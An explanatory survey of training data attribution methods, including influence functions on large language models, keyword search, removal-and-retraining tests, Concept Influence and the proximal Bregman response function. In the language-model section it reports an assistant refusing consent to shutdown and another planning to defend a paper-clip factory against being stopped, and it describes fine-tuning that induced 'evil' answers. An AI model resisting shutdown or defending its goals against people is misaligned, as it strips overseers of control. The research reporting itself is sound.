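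One objection is that a_i in Domingos's theorem depends on the query, as he notes in a remark, whereas an SVM gives each training example the same weight for every query. Suppose training has two phases of equal length, and −L′ for one training example is 1 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second, once the network has largely learned it. One query has a gradient similarity of 1 to this example in the first phase and 0 in the second, and another query has the reverse. The path kernel is the same for both queries, but the coefficient is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". They point out that, in the theorem's proof, only the network's rate of change at each moment is an exact kernel machine.

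A more serious objection is that the path kernel depends on the training run. Someone who trains an SVM chooses the RBF kernel beforehand, and it stays the same whatever the data. The path kernel exists only once training is complete, because its gradients depend on parameters shaped by all the training examples. A network that learns to represent stripes will also change which images have similar gradients. The theorem is therefore compatible with a network learning new representations, which would appear as changes in the kernel.

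Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much gradient similarity varies between runs. They trained small networks on each of two sets of handwritten characters, from four random starting points. When they scored training examples by the cosine of the loss gradients, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. The overall order was therefore fairly stable, but the highest-scoring tenth of the examples overlapped by only 55 and 35 per cent. These figures are for the gradients of finished networks, not the path kernel, but they suggest that a query's nearest neighbours depend considerably on the run.

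The proof also assumes very small steps and plain gradient descent. Courtois and colleagues derive a version for steps of ordinary size, where the error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. In their first experiment, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, this sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a small error. Domingos extends the result to training on random subsets of the data but leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent. Courtois and colleagues could not derive an equivalent for Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

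Experiments by Courtois and colleagues partly support his interpretation. When a small network learned to separate a circle from the disc inside it, its nearest neighbours by gradient similarity were much the same as those by ordinary distance. They then trained a larger network to fill in shapes from their outlines. The overlap between its output and the correct shape was 99.8 per cent on shapes like those in training, but fell to 51 per cent on a much more intricate one. Scanning each row and switching between outside and inside at every border would have worked for both. Courtois and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the network interpolates between known examples. But they trained it with a more complex algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover, and a network can fail on unusual inputs for other reasons.

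Another of their networks did learn a general rule. Its inputs were rows of 64 pixels with two marked points, and it had to tell whether the middle pixel lay between them. Ordinary distance is little help in this task, since two rows equally far from a third can have different answers. After plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, the network was correct on all 2,016 possible rows. A row's nearest neighbours by gradient similarity were those that shared exactly one marked point with it, which did little to explain how the network reached its answers. The theorem applies both to this network and to one that fails outside its training data, so being approximately a kernel machine can't by itself explain such failures.

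A kernel also doesn't have to be local. Domingos notes that the path kernel of a linear model is a dot product, which doesn't fade with distance. By the representer theorem, the last layer of the 2017 network is also a kernel machine, with the dot product of Inception's features as its kernel. The contrast Koh and Liang found is therefore better described as one between two kernels than between matching and understanding. The SVM's kernel was fixed in advance and fell off with pixel distance, while the network's came from features Inception had learned from images outside the comparison.

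## What the influential examples look like in language models

In the 2017 comparison, the RBF SVM relied on training photographs whose pixels were close to the query's. For text, the nearest equivalent of pixel distance is the number of words two passages share. Passages can share many words but differ in subject, or cover the same subject in different words. Researchers studying language models can therefore check whether the top-ranked training texts resemble the query in meaning or only in wording.

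### From shared words to shared themes

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the researchers estimated how much an extra copy of a training text would raise the log-probability of the completion. The training texts were 512-token passages from the data used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

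Many queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, a larger model that had also gone through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. The influence estimates come from the smaller, pretrained models. They concern how a model became able to give an answer, and don't explain why the assistant gave that answer instead of another.

In one conversation, the user tells the assistant that the experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it doesn't and would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of tokens with this exchange but had little else to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about a coalition government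 in Israel that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a passage from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer Hal learns that the crew is leaving and asks why. The second was about a man stranded in a desert who expects to die. These two texts share few words with the conversation, but both are about survival or parting.

Other queries showed the same change with size.

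| Query | An influential text for the smallest model | An influential text for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| a word problem about selling clips to friends | a lawsuit about the clips that held up a lift | a puzzle about the average number of friends, with the sums worked out |
| a search algorithm with variables renamed A, B, C and D | a text that repeats the letters A, B and C | the same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary names |
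| a spoof biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | a post about Nickelback, a band the spoof mentions | a satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
| a proposal that the assistant trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | a comment on parody that contains the phrase "race to the bottom" | an article on designing the objectives of a cleaning robot |

When choosing which texts to show, Grosse and colleagues skipped those whose influence was concentrated on a handful of tokens, because such texts often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether the method is wrong about these texts or the influence is real. The search algorithm in the table ranked third for the largest model after this filtering. For the spoof biography, however, the pattern held across the whole top 50. For the smallest model, all 50 texts contained keywords from the query, while for the largest they included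 satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

A test with translated queries depends less on judgement about what is relevant. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts with the most influence on the shutdown conversation, translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish, and computed the influence of the same ten texts on the translations. The influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Grosse reports in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that in the largest model it was as strong as for the English original. A Korean sentence has almost no tokens in common with an English text, so shared wording can't account for this.

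The top-ranked text also depended on which layers the calculation included. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top text contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index" when influence was computed only for the lowest or highest third of the largest model's layers. With the middle third, the top text discussed several economic indicators without using the phrase. Scoring only the last layer of a language model, as Koh and Liang did with the frozen Inception network, would probably make the ranking look more superficial than one that used all the layers.

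How researchers search the training data can have a similar effect. Grosse and colleagues first used a keyword filter to reduce the training data to 10,000 candidates per query, but the filter missed many of the thematically related texts. For most of their results, they instead scored at least 10 million unfiltered passages, still only a fraction of the training data.

Word order mattered even in the largest model. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential texts nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts about Zorald Pfaff, the fictional first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rephrasing the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the office came first. When the name came first, the influence dropped to that of the name alone. These estimates correctly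 indicated what a model would fail to learn. Other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other.

A word shared by a query and its influential texts can also reflect a shared theme. *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* describes a query in which the assistant plans the mass production of paper clips as a superintelligent agent would, and proposes to defend its factory against any attempt to stop production. Many of the 20 most influential texts for the largest model discuss an AI that turns everything into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about the risks of AI. The keyword is part of the reason for the answer, since the assistant doesn't respond this way if the user asks about staplers.

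In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But an extra copy of any one text rarely made a completion more than about a tenth more likely (an increase of 0.1 in log-probability). For six famous quotations, however, the most influential texts always contained the quotation itself, so the method can find a memorized source when there is one.

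### Facts and procedures

A text on the same theme as a query may not contain the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked the same five million pretraining passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered the whole written answer.

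For each question, they then searched the top 500 passages (0.01 per cent of the total) for the answer. For mathematical questions, they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate passages.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 passages | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| factual | 55% | 30% |
| mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The lower factual figure for the larger model doesn't show that it relied less on texts that state the fact. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened. They also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. A passage with the right answer wouldn't obviously contribute to a wrong one, so including questions the models got wrong may have lowered both figures.

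For the mathematical questions, the top passages often explained or applied the method. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One such passage was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. It contains none of the numbers in the questions, but it works for all of them. So a passage that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for the others, whereas most factual questions had their own sets of influential passages.

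The slope questions also have similar wording, which could produce the same correlation. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the remaining correlation for the real questions seemed to come from the format of the written steps.

The near absence of mathematical answers from the top 500 is harder to interpret, because the five million passages may not have contained many. In a random subset, Ruis and colleagues found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For the slopes and equations, they found just three steps. The arithmetic results suggest that the models had seen some of the necessary sums without relying on them much. For the other two tasks, the contrast with factual questions may partly be due to the sample containing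 few answers. Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare, highly influential passages in the full training data, though they consider this unlikely for such simple sums.

### Keyword search as a competitor

When the training data states a fact, a search engine might find the statement without using gradients. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a text by which of the query's words it contains, regardless of their order, and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version of this weighting, a word that occurs in one text in a thousand has a weight of log 1000, or 6.9, and a word that occurs in half of the texts has a weight of log 2, or 0.7. BM25 uses no information about the model, so it gives the same ranking for every model trained on the data.

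In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TRAK, their own method TrackStar, and Gecko, a neural network that converts texts into lists of numbers for comparison. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 was better than TrackStar in this comparison at finding training texts that state a fact. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had found a similar result in 2022. They fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't yet know, and BM25 did better than both TracIn and a comparison of learned text representations.

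In these comparisons, a method gets credit for finding a text that states the fact. A model may also have learned the fact from texts that state only part of it, so BM25 could score higher while missing some of the texts the model used. Judging an influence score also requires training a model without the text to see whether the model needed it.

### Removing the evidence and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model handled the construction correctly, the removed sentences must have mattered. The researchers then checked how many of those sentences were among the most influential in the first model.

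The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With 5.6 billion tokens, the removal lowered accuracy on negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, from 86 to 54 per cent. Accuracy also fell to chance or below on two of the other three constructions. The model still did well on the fourth, the use of quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", perhaps because the filter had missed some examples.

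For the attribution step, they used only the queries that the full model answered correctly and the reduced model did not. They scored about five million sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the words the two sentences share. The table covers the models trained on the most data. It gives the share of the ten top-scoring sentences that had the property, using whichever of the three methods (K-FAC, TrackStar or GradSim) produced the highest share.

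| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Share of the top ten | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about equal |
| negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
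| facts, openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | at most 35% | lower |
| facts, Wikipedia | as above | at most 26% | lower |

BM25's perfect score for reflexives probably results from the test's design. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the subtraction turns the query into a search for a single word that nearly always marks the construction. For facts, the same subtraction lowers BM25's score. "Paris" cancels out, so any sentence that mentions France ranks higher, whether or not it mentions Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially on facts. Neither ranking therefore shows whether keyword search or influence is generally better at finding the relevant data.

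The subtraction also requires a matching incorrect sentence, which someone investigating an ordinary answer doesn't have. Without the subtraction, the influence methods gave similar rankings for quantifiers, word order in questions, and facts, but not for reflexives or negative polarity items.

The evidence on facts is weaker than the evidence on grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues took statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", phrased each in three ways, and asked the model to choose the right name from up to 60 candidates. They considered only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training data, which left 3,221 for Wikipedia. They removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing only one of them if that name occurred fewer than 30,000 times. Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

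This small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The full model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the reduced model failed on 261 of these. The reduced model still got the other 400 or so right, along with about 160 that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing names. If "Warsaw" hardly occurs in the data, the model is less likely to give it as the answer to a question about the Czech Republic. Random differences between the two training runs may also have contributed. In that case, some of the 261 losses would be unrelated to the removed sentences, and for those facts the attribution methods would have been searching for evidence that was never decisive.

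Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and they caution that influence estimates are sensitive to the seed. They also note that their models were small and shared one architecture, and that their filters missed some relevant sentences. The low scores for facts may therefore not hold for larger models, in which Grosse and colleagues found more abstract patterns of influence.

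### Texts that look unrelated

In the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences for a fact named both of its entities, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent named just one. The sentences that didn't name both could still belong in the ranking. Photographs of brown dogs helped the ten-photograph classifier recognise an orange fish as much as photographs of other orange fish did, and a language model could learn facts from equally indirect evidence.

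Sentences that contain only one of the names can still help on this test, because the model has to pick one of the candidate names, and a name it has often seen is more likely in almost any context. If the correct answer to "X was born in ..." is Buenos Aires, many sentences that mention Buenos Aires can make it more likely than the other cities, even if none of them mentions X. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Daniel Christoph and colleagues (2025), who found that models could recall some facts whose two entities never appeared together in the training data, as far as the researchers' matching could detect. Christoph and colleagues attributed this to general preferences for frequent names and to knowledge of related facts.

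The scoring also counts some of the removed data as misses. For rarer names, the filter deleted sentences with one or both names, and the reduced model failed after losing all of them. But in the top ten, only a sentence with both names counted as a hit. A sentence that mentions a small town without the person born there could belong to the data the model needed and still count against the method.

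Some of the odd results do seem to be errors, however. About 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name a large weight when the sentence contains little else. The fragments have a plausible link to the query, but their high rank is partly an artefact. A text's apparent relevance or irrelevance is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its high rank is an error.

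For grammar, the retraining provides a stricter check. Most of the top sentences without the target construction contained something related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence would be "The boy hurt his knee", which also has a pronoun that must agree with "boy". The share of reflexives in the top ten was lower for models trained on more data, so those models drew on more of these related sentences, at least according to K-FAC. But the related sentences stayed in the reduced training set, and the model trained on it failed on the same queries, so they were not enough on their own. They may still have helped in combination with the direct examples, since a sentence can lower the loss on a query without teaching the construction by itself. Testing this would require removing only the related sentences and training again, an experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues don't report.

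Studies that changed the training data without computing influence have had mixed results. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) deleted phrases such as "a beautiful five days" and found that models still learned that the pattern was acceptable, apparently from related constructions. Miyu Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the data. Their models learned how to use a word from direct examples of the tested pattern, but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that models in removal studies could succeed partly because leftover word combinations keep accuracy slightly above chance.

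*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved the later training in several of these domains. A person looking for the sources of such a model's answer about mathematics would be unlikely to pick out the abstract sequences, though the model might have done worse without them. This makes it more plausible that the procedural passages Ruis and colleagues found are real causes, but it doesn't confirm the score of any particular passage.

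### Influence on a concept

Even a correct influence score may not measure what a researcher wants to know, because the loss on a query depends on every token in the completion. If a model gives a malicious answer that also mentions privacy law, the training texts that raise the probability of that answer will include texts about law. To find out why the answer was malicious, the researcher needs a query that measures malice.

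Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, construct such a query from the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v among these numbers. One way to find v is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the activations. The dot product of v with the activations a(q) for a query measures how strongly the concept is present. Replacing the loss on the query with this number gives

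(1/n) ∇(v · a(q)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

which estimates how the measure of the concept would change if z were removed. The sign now has a different meaning, because a text that promotes the concept gets a negative value: removing it would weaken the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, also begins to behave badly in other situations. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the models and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were.

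Removing the top examples lowered the rating in every setting, and did so more reliably on all four datasets when Concept Influence selected them than when ordinary influence did. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part. These results come from retrained models, so they don't depend on whether the selected examples look relevant to a reader.

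When asked how to get revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic and added up each group's influence. The top groups for ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking. For Concept Influence, they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of this influence came from the harmful half of the data. The legal texts may well have made the answer's exact wording more likely, but they had little to do with its malice, which the researchers wanted to trace.

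The method requires knowing in advance which concept to look for and having a direction that accurately represents it. It takes as long as ordinary influence, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the preparation of the Hessian. A simpler filter, which takes the dot product of v with the activations for each training example and uses no gradients, took 57 seconds. This filter worked well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour under test, as extreme opinions do. With the faulty mathematics solutions, it sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, while the gradient-based methods still worked.

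The simple filter did better on more ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of conversations that the filter ranked as safest produced the same score of 67 and an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when they kept very little of the data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better when they kept more than a tenth.

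## Whether the estimates match retraining in neural networks

An influence score is meant to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. Researchers have tested these predictions on networks small enough to retrain many times, and their agreement with the actual results has ranged from almost perfect to none.

### The convolutional network of 2017

Koh and Liang first tested their logistic regression model, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model meets all the assumptions behind the formula, and the predictions closely matched retraining. They also closely matched retraining for the linear SVM once its hinge loss had been smoothed.

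They then tested a convolutional network, which detects patterns by passing small filters over an image. For one misclassified digit, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the MNIST images to make repeated retraining practical. It hadn't converged after 500,000 steps; another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They used a damping of 0.01 and removed the 100 most influential images one at a time. After each removal, they trained for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters (a warm start) rather than from a random initialisation (a cold start).

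Several of these conditions make it easier for the estimates to match retraining. The network had about two training images per parameter, whereas many modern networks have more parameters than examples. Retraining started from the original trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, 6 per cent of the original run, which helps keep the parameters close to the values around which the formula makes its approximation. The top 100 images have the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

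Because training was unfinished, the loss on the query changes during the extra 30,000 steps even when no image is missing. If this drift is the same in all 100 runs, it shifts every measured change by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation but would still make the predicted sizes wrong.

### Depth, width and the choice of query

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) repeated the test on a range of networks and datasets. Basu, Pope and Feizi began with the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for this task is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Any disagreement with retraining then can't come from approximating the Hessian's inverse. They used the query with the highest loss and the one-sixth of the training examples with the most influence on it.

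For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation, and the drop was considerable by eight layers.

Basu and colleagues attribute part of the effect of depth to curvature, which increased with the number of layers. The formula accounts for high curvature by dividing by it, but its estimates go wrong if the curvature also changes over the distance the parameters move, as it did when the orange dog was removed from the ten photographs.

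Tests on a network like the one from 2017 reproduced the good match for the 100 most influential images, provided the network was trained with weight decay. But the rank correlation varied from 0.38 to 0.92 between queries. It also fell considerably for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the influence scores, where scores are low and so close together that a small error can reorder them. This poor match matters little to someone who only wants the most influential images, but a correlation of 0.86 for the top 100 doesn't describe the whole ranking.

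For larger networks, they used two queries per network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. The table lists the networks in rough order of depth and gives the rank correlations for the 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
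| small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a rank correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 when the true value is near zero, so many of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. The decline from the smallest network to the largest is too large to be chance. Weight decay helped a lot on Iris and for LeNet on CIFAR-10, but three of the deeper networks had higher correlations without it. The networks differ in other ways besides depth, so the table can't show how much of the decline depth causes.

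The last test used a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For two randomly chosen test photographs, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 50 most influential images, one at a time, and retrained the network for two further passes over the data. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. When they ran the same two passes without removing any images, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Such changes can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the retraining results were unreliable and the low correlations are weak evidence against the influence estimates.

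### Five reasons for the mismatch

Bae and colleagues traced the poor match in neural networks to five sources. They call three of them gaps, because these reflect a difference between two reasonable questions, and they call the other two errors.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the result of continuing from the trained parameters (a warm start) and the result of training again from the initial ones (a cold start). Both lead to the same parameters if the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss usually has many. For example, suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and is trained on example A with input (1, 0) and example B with input (0, 1), both labeled 1. Training leads to the parameters (1, 1). Without B, a cold start leads to (1, 0), because A doesn't affect the second parameter. A warm start without B stays at (1, 1), because the loss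 on A is already zero. For the query (0, 1), the model outputs 0 after the cold start and 1 after the warm start.

Basu and colleagues had compared the two kinds of retraining and found only small differences. Bae and colleagues found a substantial gap in their networks, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds λ to the Hessian's diagonal. This has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θₛ|² to the loss, where θₛ are the parameters at the end of training. The formula therefore estimates the result of retraining with a penalty for moving away from θₛ, which ordinary retraining does not have.

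The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Suppose a model is estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3, and training stops at 2.5. Further training would bring the estimate to 2 without the 6, or to 3 with all four numbers, so removing the 6 lowers the final estimate by 1. Naive retraining would show a fall of only 0.5, from 2.5 to 2, because it doesn't account for the effect of the extra training. The influence formula, applied at 2.5, predicts a fall of 0.875, which is much closer to 1 than to 0.5.

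The linearisation error comes from treating a full deletion as a tiny change in weight. The solver error comes from the algorithms that approximate the product with the inverse Hessian. For example, stopping LiSSA early has much the same effect as extra damping.

To measure the five sources, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained under a series of objectives. Each objective added another of the five differences, and they measured how much the network's outputs on the training data changed from one objective to the next. They tested small fully connected networks, an autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images), several convolutional networks and a small language model. In every case the three gaps outweighed the two errors, which were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. For the language model, which they trained for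 only ten passes over its data, the non-convergence gap was the largest. In a logistic regression with weight decay, all five were small.

They also varied the settings of one fully connected network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced the mismatch overall. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect on any of the five. The depth result differs from what Basu and colleagues found, though their evidence came from other networks and from correlations with retraining.

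### The proximal Bregman response function

If we accept all three gaps as part of the question, influence functions estimate what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the deletion of z, it gives the parameters that minimize

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θₛ|².

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training examples. Let f be the new output for example i and fₛ the present one. With L now written as a function of the output,

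Dᵢ = L(f) − L(fₛ) − L′(fₛ)(f − fₛ).

The first term uses the Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent line at the present output. It is zero when the output stays the same, so the present parameters minimize the first term even if training stopped early. For half the squared error, the divergence equals (f − fₛ)²/2, so the label cancels out. For the usual classification loss, it has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the labels. The second term favors a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near θₛ.

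With λ = 0, the PBRF after removing the 6 is 1.33 for the estimate that stopped at 2.5, a fall of 1.17. If training had finished at 3, the fall would be exactly 1, as in leave-one-out retraining. Without damping, the PBRF matches leave-one-out retraining for any linear model that has reached its minimum.

For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with three measured effects on the test loss.

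| Network | Rank correlation with cold start | With warm start | With PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates were almost unrelated to the results of cold-start retraining but correlated strongly with the PBRF. The exception was LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF, which was 0.52 even though the ordinary correlation was 0.93. The estimates were probably accurate for a few large effects but ranked the many small ones incorrectly. LeNet's cold-start correlation is well below the 0.51 that Basu and colleagues measured, but they used warm starts and the most influential images instead of a random selection.

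### Whether the PBRF is what a user wants to know

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. They argue that most uses don't depend on exact leave-one-out results. Someone looking for wrong labels, for instance, only needs mislabelled examples to stand out. In one test on MNIST with a tenth of the labels changed, ranking images by influence on their own loss put about 60 per cent of the changed images in the top tenth, compared with the 10 per cent expected from a random ranking.

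But people often use influence scores to explain where a model's abilities came from, which depends on what would have happened if the model had never trained on the example. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the example and makes it do worse on that example while changing little else. The result can differ from a model that never saw the example. In the model with examples A and B, only B changed the second parameter during training, and a model trained from scratch without B fails on the query (0, 1). Yet both the influence formula and the PBRF give B no effect, because the loss on B, and so its gradient, is zero at the end of training.

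Researchers usually choose λ to make the Hessian invertible, but in the PBRF it also determines how far the parameters may move. Influence estimates with different values of λ therefore approximate different quantities.

The PBRF is close to what a developer needs when trying to weaken a trained model's response to one bad example with as little disruption as possible. But a developer deciding which data to leave out of the next training run needs to know how the model would turn out if trained from scratch without them. Influence scores that correlate highly with the PBRF may still be unreliable for that decision. Testing their reliability requires changing the data and training again, as in the experiments that removed the examples selected by Concept Influence.

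The dispute hardly affects the 2017 scores for the frozen network, because its last layer reaches the same parameters from a warm or a cold start. The gaps would matter if someone extended the scores to the images used to train the frozen layers.

### Retraining as an unsteady standard

The result of leave-one-out retraining also depends on the random initial parameters and order of the examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any prediction of this result into the squared difference between the prediction and the average result over many runs, plus the variance of the results around that average. A better attribution method can reduce only the squared difference, because no property of the data explains why two runs on identical data differ.

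The variation between training runs can be far larger than the effect of one example. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing an example raises it by 0.01 on average. If we train once with the example and once without it, independently, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.14, so its sign is nearly random. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half the size of the effect, would take 800 runs of each kind. Using the same random seed for both runs helps only as long as the runs stay close to each other.

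In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose accounting for the randomness in training by treating a dataset as determining a distribution of possible models. The influence of an example is then the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One can measure the change in the average output, the variance, or the whole distribution.

Different examples can rank highest on these measures. In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average output for a query more than removing any other. Removing its neighbor changed the average only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run. A search based on averages would have missed this second point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also identified MNIST images that they predicted would have a large effect on the variance and little on the mean, and retraining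 confirmed the predictions.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest the opposite remedy, fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data so that any difference between two runs results from the change in the data. They call this single-model attribution because it concerns how changing the data would have changed one particular model. Someone investigating a deployed model may well want to know this. But the answer can depend on the seed, so a general claim about the data's effect requires averaging over several seeds.

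### What an estimate refers to

Retraining from scratch, continuing from the trained parameters and the PBRF are all ways of specifying what would have happened without an example. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that any influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour it measures, the change made to the training example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Two methods that differ in any of these can rank examples differently even when both are computed without error. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch and distinguish it from approximation error, the failure to compute a given quantity accurately.

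| Estimate | Change to the example | How the model then responds |
|---|---|---|
| gradient similarity | add weight | one gradient step from the trained parameters |
| influence function | add or remove a tiny weight | moves to the new minimum nearby |
| PBRF | raise the loss on it | stays close to its present parameters and outputs |
| warm-start retraining | remove it | continues training |
| cold-start retraining | remove it | trains from the beginning |

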